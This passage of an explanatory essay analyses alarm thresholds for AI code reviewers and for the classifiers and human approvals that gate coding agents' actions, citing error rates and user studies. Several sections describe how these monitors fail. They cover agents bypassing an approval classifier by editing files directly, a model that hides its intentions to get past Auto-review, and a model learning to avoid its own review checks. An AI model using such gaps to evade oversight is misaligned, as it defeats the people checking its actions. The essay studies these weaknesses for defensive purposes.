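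The rule needs realistic probabilities. An auditor that says 5% when the true figure is 0.5% will report far too much.

### Limited time and declining trust

The 1% threshold assumes that someone checks every report. Suppose an auditor identifies 1,000 possible vulnerabilities in a large version of the invoice application, and the team has 40 hours, enough to check 20 of them.

| Chance of being real | Suspicions | Expected real flaws |
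|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 5% | 160 | 8 |
| 2% | 800 | 16 |

All 1,000 reports pass the 1% threshold. If the auditor sends them in no particular order and the team checks 20 at random, it will find 0.7 real flaws on average, compared with eight if it checks the 20 most likely to be real. The practical threshold is therefore 20%, because checking a less likely report takes two hours that the team could use to check a more likely one.

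Declining trust can justify a higher threshold for reporting findings, even when the team has time to review more. Suppose the auditor sends only its ten most likely suspicions, six of which are real, and the team acts on 90% of the real ones, fixing 5.4 flaws. If the auditor sends the next 30 as well, the list contains 12 real flaws, but precision falls from 60% to 30%. If the team then acts on fewer than 45% of the real findings, it will fix fewer flaws than before.

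Whether trust falls that far depends partly on how busy the team is, as the experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest.

### When flaws are rare

If 1 function in 200 is vulnerable, an application with 10,000 functions has 50 vulnerable ones. A detector with 90% recall finds 45 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,950 safe functions, it raises about 498 false alarms, so only 8% of its reports are right.

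| Recall | Safe functions flagged | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 498 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Because vulnerable functions are rare, catching every one of them barely improves precision, while flagging fewer safe functions improves it a lot. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm only by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the problem is.

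*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches a computer system's activity logs for attacks. In its example, a small office's computers record a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

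Axelsson expected that if a large share of alarms were false, security staff would learn to ignore every alarm, even when they had time to investigate them all. But nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson based the prediction on studies of industrial plants.

Low precision alone isn't a good reason to withhold reports. The first detector in the table makes about 543 reports, which would take 1,086 hours to check, but the 45 real flaws among them would otherwise do damage worth 9,000 hours. Checking every report would be worthwhile for a team that could spare half a year of one person's time, but many teams can't.

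### The case for few false alarms

OpenAI chose precision over recall for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, however good its findings are. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they calculate by subtracting the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm from its expected benefit:

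```text
P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false_alarm
```

The expected value of reporting a finding is positive when the probability that it is correct exceeds (C_check + C_false_alarm) / (C_saved + C_false_alarm). If a check takes two hours, a real finding saves 200 hours, and false alarms do no further harm, the threshold is 1%. If each false alarm also wastes 20 hours by making developers ignore later comments, the threshold rises to 22/220, or 10%.

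By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. At that scale, one false comment per ten pull requests would waste a developer's time 10,000 times a day. Within OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

That figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to avoid arguing. It also gives no information about flaws the reviewer didn't report. DoorDash, a delivery company that also favours precision in its code reviewer, warns against relying on acceptance rates and thumbs-up feedback for similar reasons. It replays old pull requests to test whether a reviewer finds problems that people would act on.

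Trębacz and colleagues also found that some improvements don't require a trade-off. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

### The case for few misses

SRLabs, a security consultancy, accepts many more false alarms. About 80% of the findings from its AI tools are false, according to its report *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025). At that rate, its experts check five findings for each real flaw. If each check took two hours, finding a real flaw would take ten hours, still much less than 200 hours.

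SRLabs keeps these checks manageable by having its auditors finish their own review of the program before they use AI to look for vulnerabilities. By then they know the code, so they can more quickly reject a finding that overlooks a protection. The firm even sees an advantage in the high rate of false alarms, because it keeps auditors from trusting the tool blindly.

The tools found a few real flaws the auditors had missed, some of them severe. But they missed most of the critical vulnerabilities the auditors had found, so tolerating false alarms didn't give SRLabs high recall.

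SRLabs recommends more restraint to organisations without spare experts. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* advises them to limit the number of findings per code change. It also advises them to require evidence, such as a failing test or an argument that untrusted input can reach the dangerous operation, before anyone starts work on a finding.

A low threshold also makes sense when a second model does the first check. If checking a suspicion takes the equivalent of one minute of a person's time instead of two hours, the threshold for a 200-hour flaw falls from 1% to less than 0.01%.

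Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that works this way. In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user decides whether the agent may run a command. A fast first stage is told to block when in doubt. In tests, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders only the actions the first stage blocked. With both stages, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

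OpenAI makes a similar choice during training, where automated checks that grade a model's code can be oversensitive because no developer has to read their warnings. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same reviewer to grade code in training and to review it for developers, since a model trained too hard to pass oversensitive checks may learn to write overcautious code.

### Why inflated severity ratings spoil the queue

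Severity affects the threshold through *M*. If an auditor estimates that a flaw would do 2,000 hours of damage when the true figure is 200, it will use a threshold of 0.1% instead of 1% and report suspicions that aren't worth checking.

Inflated ratings also make it less effective to work through a long list by starting with the most severe findings. Suppose a team receives 100 real findings, 10 serious and 90 minor, and has time to examine 20. It starts with those rated Critical and picks at random among findings with the same rating.

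| What the auditor rates Critical | Critical ratings | Serious flaws examined, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 serious flaws | 10 | 10 |
| The 10 serious flaws and 40 minor ones | 50 | 4 |
| Everything | 100 | 2 |

In the last row, sorting by severity is no better than choosing at random. The auditor correctly rated every serious flaw Critical in all three cases, so counting how many serious flaws it recognises would not reveal the problem.

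Raising every rating by one level would do less harm, because most findings would stay in the same order. But findings that should be High would be grouped with those that are already Critical. Outside firms upheld only 56% of Claude's Critical ratings, so a team that started with those would find many less severe flaws mixed in.

SRLabs advises against letting AI decide severity, because judging severity requires knowing how people use the system. A team could also sort findings by the strength of their evidence, or ask the auditor to rank them against one another so that it couldn't put everything first.

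### AI review of AI-written code

The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both, though they acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ.

In another, less reassuring test, they gave the reviewer progressively less computing effort to find flaws that people had already identified. Its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. Because the test included only known flaws, it couldn't show how many unknown ones the reviewer would find.

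The reviewer and the writer also share the same underlying model. If that model doesn't detect that a new `/reports` address bypasses `require_admin`, it may add the address while writing the code and approve it during review. Lowering the reviewer's threshold won't help with a flaw it finds no sign of. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but they can't measure this directly.

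### People approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most of these actions are harmless, so users see a long series of alarms that are nearly all false.

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests in Anthropic's first account and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who received the request early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who received it after 50 or more other requests.

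Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But developers also report approving actions carelessly in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

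The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who sees only the command has much the same problem as an auditor who sees only `export_invoice`.

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The sessions were short, the requests were in plain language, and unwanted actions were common, any of which could explain the difference from Anthropic's result.

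In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants to judge. This raised the share of requests that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions. Removing false alarms didn't make these participants more careful, though the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop.

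### The classifiers that replace permission requests

Published error rates for these classifiers vary widely. "Auto-review" in the table is a separate OpenAI model that judges Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports its results.

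| Classifier and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review refused although users had approved them. Users approve requests readily, so some of those refusals may have been right.

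*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the much worse result in the third row. The study used requests such as "cancel my stale job" on systems where other people's jobs had similar names. More than a third of the agent's actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Of the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ordinary work involves fewer situations like these, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's.

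A stricter classifier isn't always the best remedy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a separate file. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command was destructive, and 102 identical-looking tasks in which it was harmless.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a wrongly blocked command |
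|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Model that reads only the command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Same model, with a report of the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reading the conversation made the model more likely to flag both dangerous and harmless commands. Caper, the researchers' system, produced the report in the last row by running each command in an isolated container and recording what changed. It undid the changes if the approver blocked the command. That evidence reduced both false alarms and misses, which changing the threshold can't do. But the test didn't include programs that detect the container and act harmlessly until they are outside it.

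### How far the comparison with security triage holds

Approving an agent's actions resembles security triage because the decision often depends on something the reviewer hasn't looked at, such as which users the router admits (for an auditor) or what the user has authorised (for an approver). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

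But an agent can respond to its reviewer, whereas a vulnerability stays the same when an auditor misses it. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, Auto-review judged 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. An agent could also look for an unsafe route that the reviewer doesn't check. Ji and colleagues saw agents bypass the classifier without intending to, by editing files directly when the usual command was missing.

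Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. So a reviewer's error rate on accidental mistakes would not reliably predict how much deliberate misconduct it would miss.

Serious misconduct may also be much rarer than ordinary bugs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that most episodes in which an agent departed from the developer's wishes caused no lasting damage to a system. Suppose a classifier has auto mode's error rates, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of safe ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of its blocks will be correct. That share falls to about 0.2% if 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous.

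That ratio is tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after a wrong block. If a person had to spend two hours investigating each block, stopping one dangerous action would take nearly 1,000 hours, which would be justified only if the action would cause very serious harm.

Recall is also harder to measure when dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI tests Auto-review on artificial cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones, so the results are reliable only to the extent that the artificial cases resemble what a misbehaving agent would do.
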